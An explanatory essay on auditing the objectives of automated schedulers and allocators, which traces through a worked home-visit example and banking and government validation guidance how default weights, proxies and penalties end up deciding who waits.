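# Auditing the objectives of automated schedulers and allocators

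## How the settings of an optimizer become policy

An operational optimizer is software that repeatedly chooses a schedule, ranking or allocation by making a score as good as possible within set limits. Home-care agencies use optimizers to plan nurses' rounds, electricity market operators to decide how much each power station generates, and repair firms to send out technicians. Similar scores rank patients for donated livers in the United Kingdom and donated lungs in the United States. Someone has to supply numbers before the software can run, and when there isn't enough for everyone, those numbers help determine who is served and who waits. Auditors of an optimizer's objective try to find out what the software optimizes for in practice, and whether anyone with the authority to choose that goal did so.

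### The parts of an optimizer

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides any optimization into decisions, objectives and constraints. The decisions are whatever the software may vary, such as which crew visits whom and when. The objective function is the formula for the score that the optimizer minimizes or maximizes. It usually adds up several terms, such as late visits, kilometres and overtime, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Constraints limit the options. The software may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one if the score is worsened by a penalty.

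*Constraints*, a documentation page for Timefold's commercial visit planner, gives the example of a technician who should finish at 17:00 but gets back at 17:10. The product counts overtime in seconds, so the plan loses 600 points if the overtime weight is 1, and 1,200 if it is 2. A term that counted minutes at the same weight would matter a sixtieth as much. The software compares hard constraints first, on a separate level, so a plan that breaks none of them and scores −1,000,000 on the soft constraints still beats a plan that breaks one and has a soft score of 0. Once a rule is moved from soft to hard, no improvement in the soft score can make up for breaking it. Solvers also allow levels in between. *Business constraints in OptaPlanner*, a chapter of a Red Hat solver manual, gives the example of a company that places profit a whole level above employee satisfaction, or the other way round.

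### Town and Valley

Suppose a home-visit service has 40 crew-hours a day. Every day 30 people in Town and 10 people in Valley ask for a visit. A Town visit takes 1 hour and a Valley visit, with the longer drive, takes 2. Serving everyone would take 50 hours, so some people have to wait, and the service counts each visit it cannot make that day as late. The manager wants as few late visits as possible. An analyst writes this as

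minimize a × (30 − T) + b × (10 − V), subject to T + 2V ≤ 40,

where T and V are the numbers of Town and Valley visits made on time (at most 30 and 10), and a and b are the weights on a late visit in each place. The analyst leaves both weights at 1.

The optimizer serves all 30 Town requests, which takes 30 hours, and spends the other 10 hours on 5 Valley requests. Five visits are late, the smallest number possible, and all five are in Valley. Half the people there wait every day, while nobody in Town ever does. An hour of crew time takes one late visit off the score in Town but only half of one in Valley, so the optimizer serves every Town request before any in Valley.

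Nobody decided that Valley should wait. The manager never mentioned places, and the analyst treated every visit alike. Making Valley wait is still an implicit objective, meaning a goal that the decisions serve in effect, whether or not anyone intended it or wrote it down.

Equal weights treat all visits alike, but they value an hour of crew time in Town twice as much as an hour in Valley. If the analyst counts late hours of care instead of late visits, which amounts to setting b at 2, every schedule that fills the 40 hours gets the same score, and the outcome depends on which one the software happens to find. With b even slightly above 2, the result reverses, and the software schedules all 10 Valley requests and 20 Town requests, leaving 10 late visits, all in Town. A schedule of 24 Town and 8 Valley visits would also fill the day exactly, and one person in five would wait in each place.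 But it leaves 8 visits late, so under equal weights it scores worse than the schedule that leaves 5 late. Fewer people wait under that schedule, which is a reason to prefer it, but no one at the service has made that argument.

Real planners use objectives much like this one. According to *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023), the four usual aims in home-care models are low transport cost, few unassigned services, few caregivers and high satisfaction. A different objective leaves different people waiting, and not always because of distance. *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) presents a tool that also selects which new patients to accept, with profit among its criteria. In its tests, revenue and feasibility affected acceptance more than geography did, and it ends by calling for research on fair acceptance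 procedures.

### Routes from setting to policy

Vendors themselves use the word "policy". *Explore Scheduling*, training material from the business-software company Salesforce, describes a "scheduling policy" as the customer's way of encoding its priorities in the scheduler. High Intensity, a ready-made policy in Salesforce's *Customize a Scheduling Policy*, aims to complete as many appointments as possible, which is almost word for word the Town and Valley objective. An organization can pick such a policy after careful thought or end up with one in several other ways.

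The shortest route from setting to policy is the vendor default. Salesforce's *The Default Scheduling Policy for Home Health* describes a button that generates a complete set of weights for home-care visits: 1 for the earliest possible visit, 1 for skill level, 1 for the priority of the worker, and 10 for sending the preferred worker. The ten-to-one ratio is a judgement about care, and an agency that presses the button adopts it. It may be the right judgement, since many patients would wait a little for a nurse they know. The agency also adopts a policy with no term for how waiting is distributed across districts. Salesforce warns that the default is only a template to start from. Other vendors' starting weights are closer to equal. Timefold sets active soft constraints to 1, except the technician's rating, which starts at 0 and so has no effect until somebody changes it. ServiceNow's *Objectives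 and constraints used with Schedule Optimization* (2026) recommends 1 as the default and 2 for more important factors.

Missing data can also trigger a default. Salesforce's *Explore Optimization* explains that the scheduler adds points for an appointment's priority, from 1,000 for the lowest of ten grades to 25,500 for the highest, and that it treats a blank as the lowest. If a clinic's referral form has no priority field, the scheduler gives all its patients the lowest priority.

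Starting values survive partly because of the advice that engineers get. Red Hat concedes that weights involve trade-offs on which stakeholders differ, but tells implementers, "Do not waste time with constraint weight discussions" at the start. It reasons that a poor algorithm does more damage than an inaccurate weight, and that users can adjust weights later through a screen. This is sensible engineering advice, but it depends on someone coming back to adjust the weights.

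A convenient proxy shapes policy earlier, when someone decides what to measure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organization cares about. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted health care costs, on the assumption that costs track need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm was a predictor,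 not a scheduler, but its ranking was used to allocate a scarce service, so the developers' choice of what to predict helped determine who received it. The count of late visits in Town and Valley is also a proxy, and it gives a missed insulin injection and a postponed check-up one point each.

Engineers add some numbers to a model only so that it will run. If no plan satisfies every constraint, a solver with only hard constraints returns no usable plan, so engineers let it break some constraints for a penalty. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes the penalties for the country's main electricity market in its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024). The penalty for breaking a constraint is its penalty factor, times the market's price cap, times the number of megawatts by which the plan breaks it. Five reserve services that steady the grid after a power station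 fails have factors adding up to 37. Cutting off customers in a region has a factor of 150, and breaching the network limits that protect equipment has a factor of 360. These factors rank what society can best do without. When the solver can't satisfy every constraint, it gives up the reserves first, then some customers' power, and only then breaches the equipment limits. AEMO explains that the 150 exceeds four times 37 so that the solver will give up the reserve services of four generating units before it cuts off any customers.

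AEMO maintains that ranking in public. It changed the national factors again from 19 September 2025, according to WattClarity's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025). In Western Australia, where market rules require AEMO to publish each urgent change with its reasons, its *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists three adjustments within five weeks. Penalties interact, so changing them can surprise even specialists who watch them closely. On 30 October 2025 AEMO changed six penalties to stop the software from breaching safety limits. On 4 December it reversed four of those changes because, in rare cases, the software was switching off facilities that should have stayed on.

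A home-visit service could accidentally create the same kind of ranking with one number. Suppose the analyst softens the 40-hour limit and sets the penalty for an hour of overtime at 0.6 because the solver runs well with that value. One more Valley visit would then add 1.2 points of overtime penalty and save only 1 point of lateness, so the solver sends the crew home and five people in Valley still wait. If an hour of overtime made a Town visit possible, it would add only 0.6 points, and the solver would schedule it.

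Tuning for speed also changes outcomes, though less visibly. Salesforce calculates that one worker's 11 appointments can be ordered in 39,916,800 ways, and a computer checking 10,000 a second would need over an hour to try them all. With 16 appointments, it would need about 66 years. Salesforce's scheduler therefore places appointments one at a time, highest priority first, then removes some at random, tries others in their place, and keeps the new schedule only if its grade is higher. It stops when its time is up. In the Town and Valley example, suppose the service accepts any plan within 20% of the best score, so 6 late visits will do instead of 5. One such plan leaves 4 people waiting in Valley and 2 in Town. Another leaves 6 waiting in Valley and wastes two crew-hours. Both score 6, and the order of the search determines which one the service gets. The effects of tuning for cost are easier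 to see. In *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers*, a medium allowance for delays combined with one-hour arrival windows lowered profit by 14.20% on average. A manager looking for savings could read that figure as the profit to be gained by making patients' waits less predictable.

Settings can also become policy through reuse. Timefold lets customers save their weights as a profile and apply it to later datasets. Suppose the service covered only Town when the analyst set every weight to 1. All visits took an hour, so equal weights favoured no one. If the service then takes over Valley and keeps the profile, half of Valley waits even though nobody has changed a setting.

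Finally, settings become policy when the staff who are supposed to catch these problems rarely override the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles with different rights to job programmes. The law required the help to suit each person's needs. But *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) found that the labour ministry had calibrated the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. The ministry later changed the split to 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. Caseworkers had the final say on every profile but corrected fewer than 4%, and they had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the computer.

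A low correction rate is ambiguous evidence of deference, because staff may have agreed with the profiles. Some caseworkers also changed the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, so their disagreement was never recorded as a correction. Deference also has causes beyond individual caseworkers. In *How Context Matters*, a separate study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concluded that policy, organization, professional norms and the technology itself shaped how staff oversaw the formula.

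### The argument that optimization always carries values

Laufer and colleagues argue that even a careful team cannot avoid value judgments when it states a problem as an optimization. The team must choose what to count, whose decisions the model covers, how to measure, which computational shortcuts to accept, and whether to act on the answer. Each choice favors some values and interests over others. Laufer and colleagues do not think this is always bad, but they object that the method looks objective and exhaustive, so people fail to ask what it left out. They list six problems that follow.

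1. Misspecified values. Designers omit a value or put it in the wrong place. As a constraint, a value tends to get the bare minimum: a developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats builds exactly the required number. As the sole objective it can crowd out everything else, since the safest car is a parked one.
2. Problematic decision boundaries. Modellers separate decisions that affect each other, such as highway tolls and car-pool lanes, or treat repeated decisions as one-offs. Predictive policing software sent officers to places with many recorded crimes, which produced more records there. If people in Valley tire of waiting and stop calling, next year's figures will show less demand in Valley.
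3. Neglect of multiple agents. The objective expresses the interests of whoever commissioned it. A company board with union members on it might weigh dividends against wages differently.
4. Mislabelling and mismeasurement. The health-cost proxy belongs here. So do the portfolio optimizers that put too much money into exactly those assets whose returns analysts had estimated worst.
5. Faulty solution steps. Developers solve a simplified or approximate version of the problem and present the answer as optimal, without stating how far off it could be.
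6. "Optimal" as a justification. People treat the word as if it settled whether a decision is right.

Any decision is the optimal solution to some problem if the options are limited enough and the objective is framed the right way. For example, it is optimal to make only Valley wait when Valley's weight is 1, and to make only Town wait when it is 3. A resident therefore learns nothing from hearing that either plan is optimal unless someone also gives the weight and defends it.

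The paper's evidence is a collection of real and invented cases, which show that each problem can happen but not how often. Its account of constraints also slightly oversimplifies how commercial software works. Laufer and colleagues describe constraints as categorical and not negotiable, which is true of hard constraints, but a soft constraint with a penalty behaves like another term in the objective. If anything, this strengthens their main point, because the penalties need values too. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025), a later work on side effects that optimizers ignore, also treats the choice of which effects to count as normative, and concedes that no framework can perfectly resolve deep conflicts of value.

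### The comparison with human discretion

Before optimizers, human dispatchers decided who waited, and nobody could inspect how they weighed one person against another. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) use this comparison to argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. People accused of discrimination may lie, and often they do not know their own reasons. With an algorithm, an investigator can find out which data went in and exactly which objective the developers set it to maximize, then change one fact about a person and run it again. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that reading the code will not reveal what an algorithm does. Investigators learn that from experiments, which they cannot run on a dispatcher's mind.

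In the Town and Valley example, the experiment takes a minute. An investigator changes two people's addresses from Valley to Town, so that their visits take 1 hour each, and runs the optimizer again. Both people are now certain to get a visit, and four of the eight people left in Valley wait. This shows that the disparity comes from the objective and the length of the visits, and the investigator doesn't have to establish anyone's motives. The manager can then change one number, which is faster than retraining a room of dispatchers who each have their own habits, and makes it easier to tell whether the change worked.

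The health-cost study bears this out. Obermeyer and colleagues could say why the disparity arose, and what would remove it, because they had the algorithm's objective function along with its inputs and outputs. There is also some evidence that unaided human judgment is a poor standard to defend. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when allocating investigations and others did not. The support reduced child injuries by 29% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The trial does not show that the algorithm would have done well alone, and part of the gain came from workers paying better attention to other information.

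Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a written objective is an advantage only if organizations store every component, including the data, and open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. In Poland, for example, the ministry kept its formula secret, and a watchdog organization obtained it only after an administrative court ruled that it was public information. In the years before the ruling, the unemployed could no more inspect the written rule than they could a caseworker's mood, and the rule applied to the whole country at once.

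For an optimizer, the record must also include the penalties, the treatment of blank fields, the time limit and the changes staff make by hand, because these shape the result along with the formula. An investigator who sees only the stated objective will give a wrong account of how the system makes decisions. Someone must also have the authority to act on the investigator's findings. Kleinberg and colleagues confine their argument to screening decisions, such as hiring or admissions, and note that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis. Scheduling is one of those kinds. Whether a given person in Valley waits depends on who else asked for a visit that day, so nobody can rerun the decision unless the service keeps all of that day's requests.

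## What existing validation practice asks, and what it leaves out

Banks already keep much of this record for the models they use to price loans and predict losses, a practice called model risk management. Regulators in several countries have published guidance on it. Operations research, the discipline behind most scheduling software, has an older tradition of validation, and the British civil service has a similar handbook. An auditor of a scheduler can draw on all of these to check whether a model serves its purpose, but they offer much less help in establishing who chose that purpose.

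### Model risk management in American banks

The current American guidance on model risk management is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaces SR 11-7, which American banks had used since April 2011.

Under the attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the Federal Reserve, a bank first compiles an inventory of its models with enough detail to understand the risks of each. (This is harder for optimizers, because few people think of them as models.) The bank then judges how material each model is, based on its exposure, meaning how much the output matters to business decisions, and its purpose, since a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks higher. Material models get thorough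 scrutiny, while the bank may simply record immaterial ones and watch for changes that would make them material.

Validation has three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, including the key modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, they look for the reason. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether new products, clients or market conditions have made the model less reliable. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they need it sooner, they should warn users of its limits and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

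All of this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), based effective challenge on incentives, competence and influence. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) It also suggests that a bank can show influence with a record of models it changed because of validation. A home-visit service could apply the same test by checking whether a reviewer has ever got one of its scheduler's weights changed.

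SR 11-7 explains well why a bank can't rely on a model's users to challenge it. Users seldom question a result that favours them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. In the Town and Valley example, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of late visits has a strong incentive to leave the weights alone. People in Valley have good reason to object, but they don't use the model, and neither text gives them a part in reviewing it.

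A bank that buys a model still has to validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code. Under SR 26-2, the bank should also document, justify and evaluate any adjustments it makes to fit the product to its business. This guidance suits optimizers with adjustable weights, but it covers only the weights a user changes. An agency would have to explain raising a weight from 1 to 3, but not accepting Salesforce's ten-to-one preference for the familiar nurse. Only the general advice to understand a vendor's design would lead a reviewer to examine that preference.

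SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

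The new text is also less specific. SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, to analyse cases where staff overrode it, and to identify and justify any proxies in its data. SR 26-2 has no equivalent instructions. An organization outside banking that wants a template for its optimizers would do better to start from the 2011 text, even though the agencies have withdrawn it.

### A scheduler under SR 26-2

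Banking guidance such as SR 26-2 doesn't bind hospitals or repair firms, but if one adopted it unchanged, the guidance's definition of a model would determine what its reviewers examined. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies count something as a model only if it is complex, draws on statistical, economic or financial theory, and turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The 2011 definition also listed mathematical theory.

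The Town and Valley optimizer falls outside this definition for two reasons. The theory behind it is mathematical, and its output (30 visits in Town, 5 in Valley) is an instruction rather than an estimate. An instruction can be carried out or not, but it can't turn out right or wrong as an estimate of a default rate can. The optimizer also reports a score of 5 late visits, which a cautious organization could call an estimate and use as grounds for including the whole system in its inventory. However, the definition more naturally supports leaving the scheduler out.

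Other schedulers fall outside the definition of a model for other reasons. Software that sorts appointments by priority points is expressly excluded as a deterministic, rule-based process with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That exclusion doesn't cover Salesforce's scheduler, which searches partly at random, but it too produces a timetable rather than an estimate. The dispatch software of an electricity market has a better claim to be a model because it works with prices and rests on economic theory, but its main output is a set of instructions to power stations.

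The guidance doesn't cover a scheduler built on generative or agentic AI, whatever its output, because the agencies excluded both technologies as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the new guidance, the OCC promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI.

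On 4 November 2026 the OCC also gave its examiners a framework for these systems, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), "super intelligence" being the US government's new term for AI. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of its failure or misuse, its authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could then rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. That principle would suit schedulers much better than a test based on estimates. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the OCC describes it as most applicable to generative and agentic systems. Neither that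 test nor the framework clearly covers a conventional optimizer with hand-set weights.

SR 26-2 does cover the forecasts that feed a scheduler, such as the expected number of requests or the expected length of a visit, if someone has derived them statistically. The health-cost score that ranked patients for extra help would also count as a model. So the guidance can apply to one part of a system and not another. In Town and Valley, a reviewer would check the assumption that a Valley visit takes 2 hours. Suppose the records show that crews need only 1 hour 40 minutes. Then the 10 hours left over from Town cover six Valley visits instead of five, and one more person gets a visit on time. Bank validation is good at finding real gains of this kind. But four people in Valley would still wait every day while nobody in Town would, and the reviewer would have had no reason to look at the weights.

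Outcomes analysis has a similar limit. A reviewer can check a forecast by comparing it with what happened. The obvious equivalent for a plan is to compare the schedule with what the crews did, which shows whether the plan was feasible. To judge whether it was a good plan, someone has to define "good", so the reviewer has to return to the objective.

### Harm that the definition of risk leaves out

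In SR 26-2, model risk is the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. Suppose, for example, that the home-visit service's contract fines it $20 for every late visit. The plan that leaves five people waiting in Valley would cost $100 a day, while the plan that leaves one person in five waiting in each place would cost $160 because it has eight late visits. A reviewer who counted only the service's money would rate the even-handed plan worse.

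The calculation does not include the wait in Valley itself. It includes a patient's missed insulin injection, or a relative's time off work waiting for the nurse, only if somebody sues, complains to a newspaper or takes their business elsewhere. The last is impossible where there is no other provider. The calculation also leaves out the burden on a nurse who always gets the split shifts, until the nurse resigns and the agency has to recruit.

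Materiality makes this worse because exposure measures how much a model matters to the organization, for example by portfolio size. An optimizer that seriously harms ten people may therefore rank below one that slightly misprices ten thousand loans.

The 2011 definition was worded more broadly. It covered "adverse consequences" of any kind, though its examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, and the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the bank as a whole ultimately bears model risk. That is a reasonable view for a bank supervisor, whose main concern is that banks don't fail. A hospital makes a mistake if it adopts the same definition for a system whose errors mostly harm patients. It can easily redefine model risk as adverse consequences for anyone the decisions affect, but someone then has to measure those consequences.

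### The British and Canadian rules

The British rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. In its *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation* (April 2026), the PRA clarified that meeting these expectations is not a condition for that permission, and told firms with the permission to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well.

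SS1/23 keeps mathematical theories in its definition of a model and requires only that a model turn input data into "output", which may be qualitative. An optimizer seems to fit, although the background section describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections. Even if a deterministic method, such as a set of decision rules, falls outside the definition, the PRA says firms should consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to it when it is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions. Firms would therefore at least be expected to consider the framework for a large rule-based scheduler that SR 26-2 excludes.

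SS1/23 says that every model should have a clear statement of purpose and design objectives, and that the inventory should compare the model's intended use with its actual use. Both would help an auditor of objectives. Firms may also consider bias by the designer when they rate a model's complexity, and the PRA's definition of bias includes giving some elements more weight than others, with results that could have ethical or social implications. This is the closest these banking texts come to describing a weight in an objective function, but firms don't have to consider it, and it affects only how much scrutiny the model gets. The consequences that count as model risk are still those for the firm itself: a weaker prudential position, breaches of law, financial loss, restrictions on its business and a damaged reputation.

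The Canadian definition is the broadest. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data "to generate results", and a timetable is a result. The previous version covered only quantitative estimates, as the law firm DWW notes. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* also separates the roles of model owner, developer, reviewer and approver, and the reviewer may examine a model's purpose as well as its workings. For models that use advanced techniques such as AI, the owner may have to consider biased outcomes and negative social and ethical implications before the institution deploys the model. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027.

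When firms commented that the definition of a model was too wide, OSFI replied that it had kept it wide on purpose. But when they asked how far downstream they should look for risks, OSFI removed the explicit reference to downstream risks and left each institution to decide what is reasonable. It also replaced a duty to identify "all stakeholders" with the defined term "model stakeholders", which covers people involved in building, using and governing the model. Only models that carry risk to the institution have to go in the inventory. A scheduler therefore counts as a model under the guideline but may be excused from most of the process because the people it harms are outside the institution.

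In a *Backgrounder* on Guideline E-23, OSFI says that it helps protect Canadians from harms associated with model failures or misuse. It may well, since a bank that checks its credit models will wrongly refuse fewer loans. But the Town and Valley optimizer does exactly what the manager asked for, so it hasn't failed, and nobody is misusing it.

### Validation in operations research

People who build optimizers for a living have debated validation for decades, and they start from the problem to be solved, where bank regulators start from the risk to the firm. Three works set out most of the vocabulary. Saul Gass, in *Decision-Aiding Models* (1983), distinguished the checks that developers make from an assessment by people who had no part in building the model and who have to decide whether to rely on it. Robert Sargent, in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, judges a model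 by whether it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Maurice Landry, Jean-Louis Malouin and Muhittin Oral, in *Model Validation in Operations Research* (1983), divided validation into five kinds, which fit the Town and Valley optimizer well:

- Conceptual validity concerns the way the modellers picture the problem. Is a count of late visits a good picture of what goes wrong when there are too few crews?
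- Logical validity concerns the step from that picture to the formal model. Does a × (30 − T) + b × (10 − V) really count late visits when both weights are 1?
- Experimental validity concerns the method of solution. A solver that stops within 20% of the best score may leave six people waiting where five would do.
- Operational validity concerns the usefulness of the answer in practice. Can the crews drive the routes, and does the plan help the manager?
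- Data validity concerns the inputs, such as the 2 hours for a Valley visit.

Of these, conceptual validity is the most thorough check of the objective. A modeller who took it seriously would ask the manager whether it matters where the late visits fall, and could find the problem in Valley before anyone wrote code. But the manager is the client, and if the client answers that only the total matters, the model is conceptually valid for that client.

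Sargent's scheme is harder to apply to optimization than to simulation. The natural way to check a simulated hospital is to compare it with the real one. But an optimizer is supposed to depart from current practice, so its schedule may differ from the old dispatcher's because it is better, or match it because it reproduces the dispatcher's habits.

### The AQuA Book

The British government's handbook, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), sets out who is responsible for putting these ideas into practice. It was first published in 2015, after a review of how government departments checked their models, and the 2025 revision added guidance on black-box systems, including proprietary products. The models to be checked include prescriptive ones, which indicate what someone should do, so the handbook covers optimizers without any need to argue over whether their outputs are estimates.

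The handbook distinguishes verification, which checks that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its users and the setting where they will use it. In Town and Valley, verification is quick. The software is supposed to minimize late visits within 40 crew-hours, and it achieves the lowest possible number, 5. Validation takes longer, because someone has to decide whether minimizing late visits was the right thing to specify.

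The work involves four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis and signs off a specification document. The analyst designs and carries out the analysis, the assurer reviews it, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The analyst should keep logs of assumptions and decisions, recording who made each one, why, and who signed it off.

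Those logs may be the most useful thing in these texts for an auditor of objectives. Had the home-visit service kept one, it would contain a line such as "weight on a late visit: 1 in both places", with a reason and a signature, and the manager would have had to look at it. This works only if the analyst recognizes the weight as a decision. The analyst in the example left both weights at 1 because that didn't seem like a decision, and so probably wouldn't have logged it.

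The handbook also covers harm to the public better than the banking texts do. It lists effects on the public among the factors that may call for more checking, along with financial, legal, operational, political and reputational effects. However, it leaves the department to decide how to weigh them.

*Verification and Validation for the AQuA Book* (Glover, 2014), a background paper for the first edition, sets out the theory behind the roles. Glover treats validation as a shared judgment by the key parties that the work is fit for purpose, reached through the agreement of "those judged competent to take such views". The analyst answers for the content, the assurer for the process and the commissioner for the outcome. Glover also wants analysts to question the story behind a request, and warns that errors often originate in how the work was first conceived. Glover cites an informal survey of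 experienced civil service analysts, which found that 80% of errors concern the process and 20% the content. These figures are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that a review confined to formulas would miss most errors.

If validation is an agreement, it matters who takes part. Glover expects the commissioner to work out whose support the checking process needs. A good commissioner might well include patients, but one who invites only finance and operations has still followed the procedure.

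| Practice | Question it puts to the objective | Who answers | What goes unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve | Does the design suit the bank's purpose, and do outputs match events? | Experts with the independence and standing to get changes made | Whether the purpose is fair to outsiders; possibly everything, if the system produces no estimates |
| SS1/23, Prudential Regulation Authority | Does the model have a clear purpose, and does its actual use match? | Validators with no stake in approval; a named senior manager answers for the framework | What the objective costs people outside the firm, unless the firm suffers too |
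| E-23, OSFI | Is there a clear reason for the model, and is it fit for that purpose? | A reviewer independent of the developers, then an approver | How far harm spreads downstream, unless the institution chooses to look |
| Operations research (Gass; Landry, Malouin and Oral; Sargent) | Does the model represent the problem well enough for the decision? | Modellers and their client; for Gass, also people who did not build it | Who was entitled to define the problem |
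| AQuA Book, Government Analysis Function | Does the analysis meet the commissioner's requirements and suit its users? | The commissioner signs the specification; an independent assurer checks the work | Whether the people affected would have specified something else |

### Audits that begin after the choice of objective

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) make a complaint about AI audits in general that is close to the right-hand column of the table. They argue that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen a system's objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". In their account, officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, auditors measure the system against that target, and the choice then returns to the public with the auditors' approval.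 Ragnedda and Ruiu call this bias laundering and stress that it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

Their main example is the health-cost algorithm, which they describe as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every consequential audit to establish who defined the problem and which alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Regulators could add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews without setting up a new agency.

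A bank validator could reply that conceptual soundness already covers this. Reviewers under SR 26-2 examine key modelling choices and qualitative judgments, which surely include the choice of what to predict. SR 11-7 went further and told banks to identify, justify and document their proxies. A validator who followed this instruction would have asked the developers of the health algorithm for evidence that cost tracks need equally well for Black and White patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost did not. On this view, the method is complete but nobody applied it.

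The reply is right about proxies, since a reviewer can compare a proxy with what it stands for and find a gap. It is much weaker about purposes, because the organization supplies the purpose against which reviewers judge soundness. The cost score fails if the health system says it wants to find the patients with the greatest need, but passes if the stated purpose is to find the patients who will cost the most, even though the same patients go without help.

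Town and Valley is an even harder case for the validator, because the manager wanted as few late visits as possible and the objective matches that purpose exactly. Under SR 11-7, design judgments should also be consistent with published research and sound industry practice. The objective would pass this test too, because keeping the number of unassigned services low is one of the four usual aims in research on home-care scheduling. The test can't detect faults that are widespread in the research and the industry.

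Ragnedda and Ruiu's example of the health algorithm shows that a bad target can do great harm, but they don't cite an audit that examined and approved such a target. Certification of an unequal policy therefore remains a plausible risk rather than a documented event. They also acknowledge that some frameworks already ask about purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, asks organizations to document what a system is for and to decide whether to go ahead with it.

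Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not make policy, which is the obvious objection to their proposal. They answer that the objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny. An auditor of the home-visit service would not have to prefer one plan over another, and would only need to report that the equal weights put all the waiting on Valley, that sharing it evenly would make three more visits late, and that nobody at the service has signed off on the choice.

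## Finding the optimizers and choosing which to audit first

An auditor can't report on a scheduler's weights until someone has noticed that the scheduler exists. Banks keep inventories of their models, but an organization that lists only what its staff call a model, or AI, will overlook many schedulers. The Dutch enterprise agency RVO had published 4 algorithms in the national register before it set up a task force to look for others. The task force identified 38, according to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Those were algorithms of all kinds, not just schedulers, but the difference suggests how much an organization can miss without a deliberate search.

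### Searching by decision

The auditor starts by asking each department what it is short of, and then who waits, who travels, who gets the weekend shifts and who is refused. At the home-visit service this produces a short list of decisions, such as which patients get a visit today and which nurse drives to Valley. For each decision the auditor picks a recent case, perhaps a patient in Valley who waited on Tuesday, and traces it back through every screen and file until someone can explain why that patient waited. Tracing cases helps because staff who don't realize they use an optimizer can usually still say where a particular list comes from.

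Some settings are in configuration files, which list weights by name. Penalties are often written into the code itself. Searching for large round numbers such as 10,000 helps find them, because engineers tend to pick those when they only want the solver to avoid something.

Tie-breaking rules are harder to spot. In Town and Valley, all the full schedules tie when the weight on a late Valley visit is 2. If the software keeps the first schedule it finds and works through the requests alphabetically by district, it takes Town's requests first, and the same five people wait as under equal weights.

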